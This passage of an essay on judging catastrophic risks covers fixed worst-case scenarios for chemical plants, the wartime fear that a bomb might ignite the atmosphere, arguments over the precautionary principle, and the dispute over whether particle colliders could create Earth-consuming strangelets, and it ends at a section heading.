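A tank with 10,000 kilograms of a toxic gas therefore releases 1,000 kilograms a minute, whoever does the calculation. Neither the manager nor a frightened neighbor can alter the scenario by assuming a favorable wind or adding an epidemic. The regulators judged the scenario's plausibility once for every plant, so nobody has to debate it. Slovic's objection that nobody knows how to do a worst-case analysis doesn't apply here.

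The rule also rewards some real improvements. If 50 cubic meters of liquid spill and spread to a depth of one centimeter, the pool covers 5,000 square meters. A wall that confines the pool to 500 square meters cuts the evaporation rate to roughly a tenth, which shortens the distance the company has to report.

Other ways to improve the result are more doubtful. A company that replaces one 50-ton tank with five 10-ton tanks reduces the quantity in its worst case by 80%, though the site still holds as much as before. This makes the plant safer if only one tank is likely to fail at a time, but does little if an earthquake or an explosion could break all five.

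Companies must also describe at least one less extreme but more likely accident, so neighbors and emergency services get more than one scenario. This is a modest version of what the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, and it takes little work because the regulations specify so much of the method.

Calculating a worst case doesn't ensure that anyone can deal with it. American offshore drillers had to make a similar calculation, and BP estimated that the worst blowout from its Macondo well would release 162,000 barrels of oil a day. When the well did blow out, it initially leaked about 62,000 barrels a day, less than half that amount, according to later estimates by government scientists. BP had stated that it could respond to a worst-case spill, but the oil flowed for 87 days.

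The greatest weakness of fixed inputs is that they cover only the dangers regulators thought of. A fertilizer company in the town of West, Texas, had filed a plan for a leak of ammonia, which was on the EPA's list. It also stored ammonium nitrate, which can explode but was not on the list. In April 2013 the ammonium nitrate caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people.

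## Must a catastrophe be shown to be impossible?

Regulators can add a chemical to their list after it explodes, but nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone. Physicists seem to have first taken such an accident seriously in 1942, when a few met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Edward Teller raised the fear that a bomb might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere.

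An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by joining together, which is called fusion, but because they repel each other, they fuse only at extreme temperatures. Teller worried that a bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, more nitrogen would fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world.

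Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. Bethe recalled calculating in 1942 that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely." Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test.

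A fire keeps spreading only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed, as a worst case, that any two nuclei that touched would react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

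At around 100 billion degrees, the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, an uncomfortably small margin. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters. Even then, the electrons would have lost further energy to light through Compton scattering, and the reaction would have died out.

The report left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way than it had considered. It also described further work as highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

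### Three in a million

Compton had overseen early work on the bomb, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had told him about Teller's fear. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved higher than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

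It is unclear where this number came from. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the 1946 argument convincing but points out that it contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. In the 1970s Bethe had instead said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected Buck. Horgan's retelling changes it to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

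Suppose Compton did set his limit at three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed that many people in well under a day. If only the people then alive count, a small chance of shortening the war could have justified the risk. Anyone who finds that conclusion appalling probably thinks that the end of humanity is much worse than the deaths of everyone then alive, or that nobody had the right to take such a gamble.

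### The argument for shifting the burden

In March 1946, the US Navy was planning to explode an atomic bomb under water. Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics later that year, objected to gambles of this kind. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted anyone could imagine what might happen under such new conditions. He thought the case for running "even the slightest risk" of so great a catastrophe was very weak.

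The reasoning behind objections like his can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. If the catastrophe happens, the loss is total and irreversible.
2. If the delay turns out to have been needless, people can make up for what they lost by waiting.
3. Nobody can show that the probability of the catastrophe is small enough to accept.
4. So whoever proposes the act must show that the catastrophe is impossible, and should not go ahead until they have done so.

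The premises resemble Rawls's conditions for maximin, but the conclusion also places a burden of proof on one side, which loses the argument if it can't supply the evidence.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The first two premises are likewise a good reason to place the burden on the person who wants to explode the bomb. But a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that innocence is impossible. Who bears the burden and how much proof they need are separate questions, and the fact that one mistake is worse than the other doesn't by itself justify requiring complete certainty.

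The third premise is supposed to fill that gap. If nobody can show that the probability is small, it seems that people can be reassured only by showing that it is zero. But showing that a catastrophe is impossible is harder than showing that it is very unlikely, and anyone who did so would also have shown that the probability is small. If the third premise is true because all scientific arguments are fallible, a proof of impossibility is fallible too, and no evidence could meet the standard the conclusion sets.

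### Ruin and repetition

The strongest modern version requires slightly less than proof of impossibility. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) require "scientific near-certainty" of safety from anyone proposing an act that might cause ruin. They use "ruin" to mean harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed, such as human extinction. For harm that stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

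"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" applies the principle only where harm can spread globally and the distribution of outcomes has "fat tails," which means that a single extreme event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has fat tails because one billionaire can own more than millions of other people together, while body weight does not, because even the heaviest person adds little to the total weight of a large crowd. On this basis the paper exempts vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power, since a reactor accident does limited damage and engineers have studied it extensively. It does not exempt genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread too widely to be recalled.

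Their main reason for treating ruin differently is that a society that survives one small risk of it will usually go on to take another. Suppose a society repeatedly takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of surviving n of these risks is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ:

| Number of risks taken | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
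| 50,000 | 0.7% |

Each risk looks acceptable by itself, but a society that accepts all of them will almost certainly be destroyed. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the risks staying the same size. If people learn from experience and each risk is half as large as the one before, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however many risks they take. Their chance of surviving forever is then about 99.98%.

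The source of the uncertainty also matters. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, distinguishes the chance of rolling a two with a die from the chance that physicists are mistaken about a law of nature. The die can give a different result each time, but the law stays the same. Suppose that in 1945 there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that physicists were wrong and that a certain type of bomb would always ignite the air. Exploding 10,000 identical bombs would have been hardly more dangerous than exploding one, because the first would have settled the question. The table is therefore better read as describing a society that keeps inventing new things, each with its own unknown danger, not repeated tests of the same bomb.

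### Why zero cannot be the standard

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on repetition. Extinction lasts forever, so they treat the harm as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

This reasoning applies to every action. As Calogero points out, everything a person does, including taking a breath, has some nonzero probability of causing the end of the world. If that outcome is infinitely bad, breathing has infinite expected harm, and so does holding one's breath. Every option then comes out equally bad, as under maximin when an imaginative planner could think of a way for any option to destroy humanity.

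Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are "practically of probability zero," because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. This is a sensible reason not to worry about everyday acts such as breathing. But they treat the harm as infinite, and any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinity. To ignore such risks, they have to use a plausibility threshold or treat the harm as enormous but finite.

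A finite harm can still justify great caution. If humanity faces a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin each year, it can expect to last about 10,000 years. Reducing the chance to 1 in a million would raise that to about a million years, a huge benefit that doesn't depend on reducing the chance to zero.

Calogero's point also undermines the second premise of the burden-of-proof argument. People can make up for a delay only if it ends. If the proposer has to prove something that nobody can prove, the delay becomes a permanent ban, and the loss from that ban may be very large.

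Even without requiring a zero probability of catastrophe, we can distinguish exploding an atomic bomb from taking a breath by comparing the danger of acting with the danger of not acting. Hansson's tests use this reasoning, and so does *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg 2008) in answering a similar objection about dropping a pencil. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel. They didn't cancel for the atomic bomb in 1942, because Teller had described a mechanism that heating the air might set off and leaving it unheated could not.

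Calogero suggests comparing artificial risks with natural ones. He cites an estimate that the Earth has about a 1 in 100 million chance per year of being hit by an asteroid more than 10 kilometers across, which would probably end human life. He thinks a worthwhile project should add much less risk than this, perhaps 10,000 times less. He would therefore probably approve a project if he had a reliable guarantee that its risk of ultimate catastrophe was below one in a trillion per year.

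That figure suits a few large projects, but not something anyone can do at home. If six billion people each imposed an independent risk of one in a trillion every year, the total risk would be about 0.6% a year, and humanity would have about a 5% chance of lasting another 500 years. Calogero therefore thinks that dangerous activities that small groups can carry out, such as some experiments in genetic engineering, need special attention. His benchmark also depends on values. Kent argues for far stricter limits in some cases, and someone who valued a project's benefits highly might accept a looser one.

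### The dangers of holding back

A different objection is that refusing to act can also cause a catastrophe. Sunstein made this argument against strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). One of his targets was the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, in which a group of environmentalists placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, even if scientists have not fully established the danger. He argued that regulating an activity, banning it and leaving it alone can all create risks to health or the environment. A principle that forbids every such risk therefore forbids all three options.

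He thinks people miss this because they pay attention to only some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the harm a new drug might do seems worse than the harm of going without it. They also tend to believe, wrongly, that nature is benign.

Taleb and colleagues can avoid much of this objection because their principle covers only ruin. They discuss golden rice, a crop engineered to contain a precursor of vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind and kill poor children, but it can't wipe out humanity, so their principle doesn't forbid banning the rice. They add that there are other ways to supply the vitamin. Their reply is consistent, but it requires accepting a known harm to children to avoid a danger nobody has specified. It is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the rice could cause ruin.

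That evidence is thin. Taleb and colleagues give reasons to think that a mistake with modified crops could spread widely and be hard to undo, but many irreversible changes to farms and wild plants would fall far short of ending human life. They make a stronger case against the argument that the crops must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet. Farmers have grown these crops on a large scale for about 30 years. If the chance of disaster were a constant 9.5% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 30 years safely. So the record alone is consistent with quite a high risk, and showing that the crops are safe requires biological evidence as well.

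They reply to Sunstein's remark about nature that their argument relies on nature's long record of survival and doesn't require nature to be benign. This argument gives good reason to be wary of disturbing something that has worked for millions of years, but much weaker reason to leave recent human arrangements alone. A world that burns coal and stores thousands of nuclear warheads has only a short record, so someone who proposes to change it should not automatically bear the heavier burden of proof.

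They also prefer removing a source of danger to adding a new remedy, because the remedy may have unexpected effects of its own. This is good advice when people created the danger and can stop creating it, but it doesn't help against an approaching asteroid.

Demanding proof of safety only when ruin is possible doesn't help if both options could lead to ruin. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that might destroy civilization, and the only way to deflect it is an untested device that might itself cause a global disaster. If the engineers must prove that the device cannot do so, it is fair to ask opponents of using it to prove that the asteroid will miss. Neither side can provide such proof, so the sensible course is to compare the two risks as well as the evidence allows.

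The wartime physicists had a milder version of this problem. In 1942 they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Buck quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so he evidently considered even that defeat less than total ruin. By the time of the first test in July 1945, Germany had surrendered, removing the original reason for haste. But the war with Japan was still killing people, and nobody could have restored the lives lost during a delay. The second premise is rarely true without exception. The argument usually depends on whether the harm from waiting is small compared with the catastrophe.

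### When the safety argument may be wrong

The third premise, that nobody can show the probability to be small enough, gets its best support from Ord and colleagues. They point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The overall probability combines the two cases, as in the ice-sheet example:

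P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) means the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) means its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The result is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

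The allowance for error matters mainly when the claimed probability is tiny. If a report gave a 10% chance of disaster, the same allowance would raise it to at most about 10.0001%. An estimate of one in a billion could also be too high, but that is no reassurance, because the true probability can be at most one in a billion lower and could be far higher.

Ord and colleagues think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. They cite an analysis which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A paper can also contain an important mistake and never be retracted. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers, but an argument with many steps gives them many opportunities to make one. If each of 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of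 at least one error is about 0.3%.

An argument can fail because of a faulty theory, a faulty model or a faulty calculation. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

Their example of a faulty model is especially relevant to the atmosphere. In 1954 Los Alamos physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. They had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. So some of the world's leading experts missed a serious error in their calculation, even though they knew the stakes were high.

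But an error in a calculation doesn't necessarily make the catastrophe possible. That depends largely on the size of the safety margin. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the US government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory to look at it again. The laboratory's director described the results in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His researchers considered a 375-megaton explosion, 25 times as powerful as Castle Bravo, and for most of the reactions they assumed rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the measured ones. In their calculation, the burning still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion.

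A mistake like the one in 1954 could therefore have made the Livermore calculation wrong without making the atmosphere flammable. A large margin lowers P(X | not A) in the formula because most possible flaws would still leave the catastrophe impossible. Pointing to such a margin seems a better way to defend a safety argument than insisting that the argument contains no mistakes.

Independent arguments also help. Suppose two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. If the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the possibility that both arguments are flawed adds 1 in a billion to the risk. Arguments that depend on the same theory don't reduce the risk this much, because they will fail together if the theory is wrong.

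Ord and colleagues apply the test to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should believe the original report. The estimate would then be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure.

### The Large Hadron Collider figures

They then applied the formula to the published argument that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth, and asked how much confidence in it would be enough.

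They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, roughly the world's population at the time, and left out future generations. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. The probability of destruction then had to be below:

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 6.5 million

Next they made what they considered a generous assumption, that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. Physicists had run an earlier collider at Brookhaven for five years before anyone noticed a significant gap in one of the arguments for its safety. Dividing the limit by 1 in 10,000 gives the highest acceptable probability of disaster if the argument was flawed:

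(1.5 × 10⁻⁷) / 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.15%, or about 1 in 650

Ord and colleagues thought it would be overly bold to assume, without a substantial argument, that the chance was below 0.15%. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final and that someone should try to estimate the missing quantities, but not that the collider was dangerous.

The 0.15% is more doubtful than the rest of the calculation. If the safety argument is flawed, we are left with whatever we would have believed without it. A chance of 1 in 650 means that if 650 similar machines all had flawed safety arguments, we should expect one of them to destroy the planet. Many physicists would find that absurdly high. They may well be right, since a flaw in an argument against a danger is not evidence that the danger exists. But their view is an intuition, and they would need to justify it. The formula is useful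 here because it shows which number the two sides disagree about.

The choice of 1,000 expected deaths is just as open to dispute. Many people would reject a physics experiment that was certain to kill 1,000 bystanders. If the limit were one expected death, the 0.15% would become 0.00015%, or about 1 in 650,000. Counting future generations would lower that figure much further.

### How much proof to ask for

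The formula also shows why even a sound proof of impossibility does not justify complete certainty. If a report finds that a catastrophe is impossible, P(X | A) is zero, but P(X | not A) × P(not A) remains. Bethe's statements about igniting the atmosphere illustrate this. Shortly after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely." In the 1970s, in the reply to Dudley that Inside Science quotes, he wrote that it was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He could have defended both statements, because the laws of physics as he understood them ruled the reaction out, but he could still have been very slightly unsure that he had understood or applied them correctly.

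So the burden-of-proof argument is right about who should supply the evidence when an act might cause ruin and waiting is cheap, but it asks for too much. A proposer could meet one of three more realistic standards, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Well-tested laws exclude the catastrophe by a wide margin.
2. The evidence keeps its probability below a figure that people agreed on in advance.
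3. Experts judge it to be very unlikely.

The argument that a nuclear bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere now meets the strongest standard. Bethe (1946) explained that an atomic bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centers of ordinary stars reach about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements, and even there the relevant reactions take millions of years. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside stars also depend on theory. His main argument used the theory of how nuclei overcome their repulsion, which experiments had repeatedly confirmed. Bethe still wanted physicists to do a new analysis before testing any improved bomb. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with 20 times its actual amount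 of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

The next best standard is an agreed limit on the probability of catastrophe. People should set it before they see the results, or the physicists who want to run the experiment may decide that whatever figure they obtained is low enough. Because the result is an upper bound on the risk, a proposer whose bound exceeds the limit can look for a better argument. This standard is therefore less likely than a demand for impossibility to turn a delay into a ban. The bound should also allow for mistakes in the argument behind it.

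An expert's opinion that something is very unlikely is often enough when people can repair the harm, but it is not enough for ruin unless the expert can explain what excludes the danger or limits its probability. Adding a number doesn't necessarily improve the opinion. As far as anyone can tell, no calculation produced Compton's figure of three in a million, although it looks like an agreed limit that a calculation had met.

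This ranking assumes that the laws have been tested under conditions like those of the proposed act. Bethe was confident that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, partly because physicists had already done laboratory experiments on particles with more energy than those around a bomb. He warned against extending that confidence to higher energies, where he expected new phenomena. A collider is built to reach higher energies, so its designers have more reason to look for evidence that does not depend on existing theory.

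## The dispute over collider safety, and who should judge a catastrophic risk

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which makes two beams of gold nuclei collide head-on. *The Black Hole Case*, a 2009 article by the law professor Eric Johnson, describes how the dispute began. A reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but added that the collider might produce strangelets, which are lumps of a new kind of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible," but the press began asking about it.

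The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They finished a first report that September and revised it the next year. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters. They ruled out the first, black holes, because even on generous assumptions gravity in the collisions would be about 10²² times too weak. The second was that a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have collided in a similar way about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe that could have affected us, without causing this. The collider would add only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The third possible disaster, involving strangelets, was harder to rule out.

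### How a strangelet could consume the Earth

Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called up quarks and down quarks. A third type, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays almost at once. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter containing all three might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A nucleus can't easily turn into this "strange matter," because many of its quarks would have to change at the same time. But an existing lump of strange matter might grow by absorbing nuclei.

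A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless on Earth, because it would repel nuclei, which are also positive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described what a negative one might do. They worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Their chain of events runs as follows:

1. A collision produces a negative strangelet, which comes to rest in the surrounding material without breaking up.
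2. It attracts a nucleus and absorbs it.
3. It captures electrons or emits positrons (positively charged electrons) until its charge is negative again, and then absorbs another nucleus.
4. When it weighs about 0.3 billionths of a gram, solid matter can no longer support it and it sinks to the center of the Earth.
5. Above about 1.5 billionths of a gram it is larger than an atom. Its charge no longer matters, and gravity and heat may keep feeding it until it has consumed the planet.

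The Earth would end up as a ball with a radius of about 100 meters. If the process were fast, it would release enough energy to resemble an exploding star.

### The argument from theory

Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that strange matter could cause a catastrophe only if it were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, those lumps were negatively charged, and the collider could make one. They thought each of these conditions was unlikely.

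Their argument about charge is a good example. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, while down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of the three cancel out. Because strange quarks are heavier, a lump should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it with a small positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to make the lump fall apart. Making a strangelet would require hundreds of quarks to stick together, but the collisions are so violent that the quarks would be flying apart.

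This is much better than simply asserting that disaster is unlikely, because a critic can examine each step. But the steps depend on the same theory. Calogero noted that a strangelet of the relevant size would contain roughly 900 to 1,200 quarks, and that nobody could reliably calculate how so many would behave together. If physicists had misunderstood that behavior, they could be wrong about several of the conditions at once.

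Suppose someone gives three of the conditions a chance of 1 in 1,000 each. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in a billion. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that physicists have misunderstood large groups of quarks, in which case each condition would have a chance of 1 in 10. This possibility adds 1 in 10 million to the chance of all three, which is 100 times the original figure.

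Jaffe and colleagues accepted that they could not calculate such things perfectly, but argued that theory can still be trusted when it leaves a safety margin of many orders of magnitude, and that several robust arguments would have to fail together. That is reasonable, but they did not estimate the probability of such a failure.

### What the Moon and the stars can rule out

Both groups also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and its soil contains iron. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If such collisions readily produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would itself have become a strangelet. From the Moon's survival, Jaffe and colleagues derived upper limits on the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years. The limits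 ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on which collisions they counted.

Dar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so any strangelet the collision produces flies off at nearly the speed of light and will probably break up before it stops. In the collider, the beams meet with equal energy, so a strangelet could be almost at rest. As a worst case, they assumed that collisions make only strangelets that move slowly relative to the center of mass of the colliding nuclei. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then break up, while those made at Brookhaven could survive, and the Moon's existence would put no useful limit on the risk.

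The physicist Adrian Kent (2000) pointed out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the limit could fail without any special assumption about speed. It would fail if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei, such as gold, could make a dangerous strangelet. Nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and too few have collided on the Moon to give any limit. The Brookhaven physicists had noticed this but left it out of their summary.

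Dar and colleagues replaced the Moon with supernovae. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, much as the beams do in the collider. A slow strangelet from such a collision would drift until a new star formed around it, and would then destroy the star. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. This limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 20 billion collisions a year:

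10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years

If strangelets destroyed stars too slowly to cause visible explosions, the limit could be 100 times weaker.

This argument has gaps too. A strangelet that lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years would decay in space before it reached a star, yet could survive long enough in a laboratory to start absorbing nuclei. The limit also assumes that strangelets traveling at up to a tenth of the speed of light usually survive hitting other nuclei, and it depends on the cube of that speed. If they survive only at up to a hundredth of the speed of light, the limit becomes 1,000 times weaker, or 2 in 100,000 over ten years.

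None of this showed that the collider was dangerous. As Calogero pointed out, an upper limit on a risk is not an estimate of it, so failing to establish a low limit removes only one reason for reassurance. Someone who had relied on the supernovae should return to whatever confidence the theoretical argument had justified, since Kent's objections did not affect that argument.

As Jaffe and colleagues complained, people can defeat any limit on the risk by inventing worst-case assumptions. Dar and colleagues gave an example that would defeat their own limit, which is that strangelets might be stable only up to about the mass of the Earth, so they would destroy our planet but not stars. That would require certain constants of nature to fall within a range of about one part in 10⁴⁹. The assumption that only gold nuclei could produce strangelets is far less contrived, since physicists expected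 larger strangelets to be more stable. Calogero's rule was to use worst-case assumptions "within reason," which excludes the Earth-mass assumption but probably not the one about gold.

### Overstated reassurances

In their 1999 papers, both groups said their limits were enough to show that the collider was safe. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 in a billion a year, running it that long would carry about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. They had shown only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early on.

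The first Brookhaven report made a worse mistake. Its limits from the Moon were ten times weaker than those in the revised version, and the physicists described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error." Kent later suggested how they might have gone wrong. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider were practically certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. More generally, if q is the chance of disaster at the collider, the chance that the Moon would have survived is:

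e^(−10,000q)

If q is 1, the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. If q is 1 in 10,000, it would have had a 37% chance. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster at the collider, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

After Kent complained, the Brookhaven physicists removed these reassurances. In their revised report of May 2000, they said that they were not trying to decide what risk is acceptable and that theory alone is sufficient. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response. But as he understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original.

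### Would anyone proceed at the limit?

Kent proposed that when physicists offer a risk bound as sufficient reassurance, we should ask whether we would still go ahead with the experiment if the risk were exactly that high. If not, the bound alone isn't good enough.

He applied this to the limit from supernovae. About six billion people were alive, so a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone meant:

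0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent was confident that no government would approve a collider certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through a radiation leak, and he guessed that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. De Rújula would have been right if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. Kent was asking whether the limit was low enough to end the discussion, and it was too high for that.

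Kent then compared the collider with British policy on nuclear waste. For rare natural events that could cause serious radiation injuries at a disposal site, the policy limited the risk to one in a million a year. Such an event might kill about five people. Spreading the same number of expected deaths over the whole world gives:

(0.000001 × 5) / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Because people usually consider a disaster that kills many at once at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, Kent concluded that the acceptable risk should be far below this. He put the figure at 10⁻²² a year if the loss of future generations also counts.

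The table compares the figures in the dispute, with the ten-year limits converted to yearly averages. The last column gives the expected deaths per year if the risk were as high as the figure allows.

| Figure | Chance of destroying the Earth per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest revised limit from the Moon | 1 in 1 million | 6,000 |
| Main limit from supernovae | 2 in 1 billion | 12 |
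| Calogero's benchmark | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.006 |
| Kent's comparison with radiation policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000006 |

One objection to the comparison with radiation policy is that the collider passes easily if the policy's aim was to limit the danger to each individual. At the supernova limit, each person would face a 2 in a billion chance of death per year, which is 500 times lower than one in a million. Kent gets his much stricter figure by counting total deaths. There is good reason to count them, since most people think it matters whether an accident kills five people or everyone. But anyone who wants the stricter figure has to defend counting total deaths, and can't just cite the British rules.

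### Leaving out the benefits

Kent's critics also objected that he counted the harm and ignored what the experiments might achieve. He considered this partly fair. The objection doesn't affect his point about 120 deaths, because people who would refuse to kill 120 bystanders already know that the research has some value. It matters more when the risk is 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which amounts to 0.00006 expected deaths over ten years. If the research had even a one in a million chance of leading to a discovery that saved 1,000 lives, it would save 0.001 lives on average, about 17 times the expected deaths. But unforeseen discoveries can also do harm, and nobody can calculate the chance of either outcome.

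The American judge Richard Posner tried to include the benefits in a book of 2004. As Johnson recounts, he valued them at $2.1 billion and put the cost of building and running the collider at $1.7 billion. He put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, and its cost at $500 trillion. The result was a net loss of $100 million:

$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (0.000001 × $500 trillion) = −$0.1 billion

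Johnson changed two of the inputs to values that seemed no less reasonable. With benefits of $3 billion and an extinction cost of $180 trillion, the calculation showed a net gain of $1.1 billion from the collider. He concluded that such calculations are of little use here.

That seems too pessimistic, because a break-even calculation can use the same figures without Posner's guess about the probability. Apart from the danger, his collider is worth $400 million. If extinction is valued at $500 trillion, the collider is worth running when the total chance of disaster is below about 1 in 1.25 million, and the main supernova limit of 1 in 50 million is well below that. But Posner valued each life at only $50,000, on the theory that people demand very little to accept tiny risks. Economists more often use about $5 million. Six billion lives would then be worth $30 quadrillion, and the break-even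 chance would fall to about 1 in 75 million, which is lower than the supernova limit. So the limit could have justified the collider only for someone who put a low value on lives and trusted the assumptions behind the limit, and everyone else needed the theoretical argument.

### Two teams and a limit set beforehand

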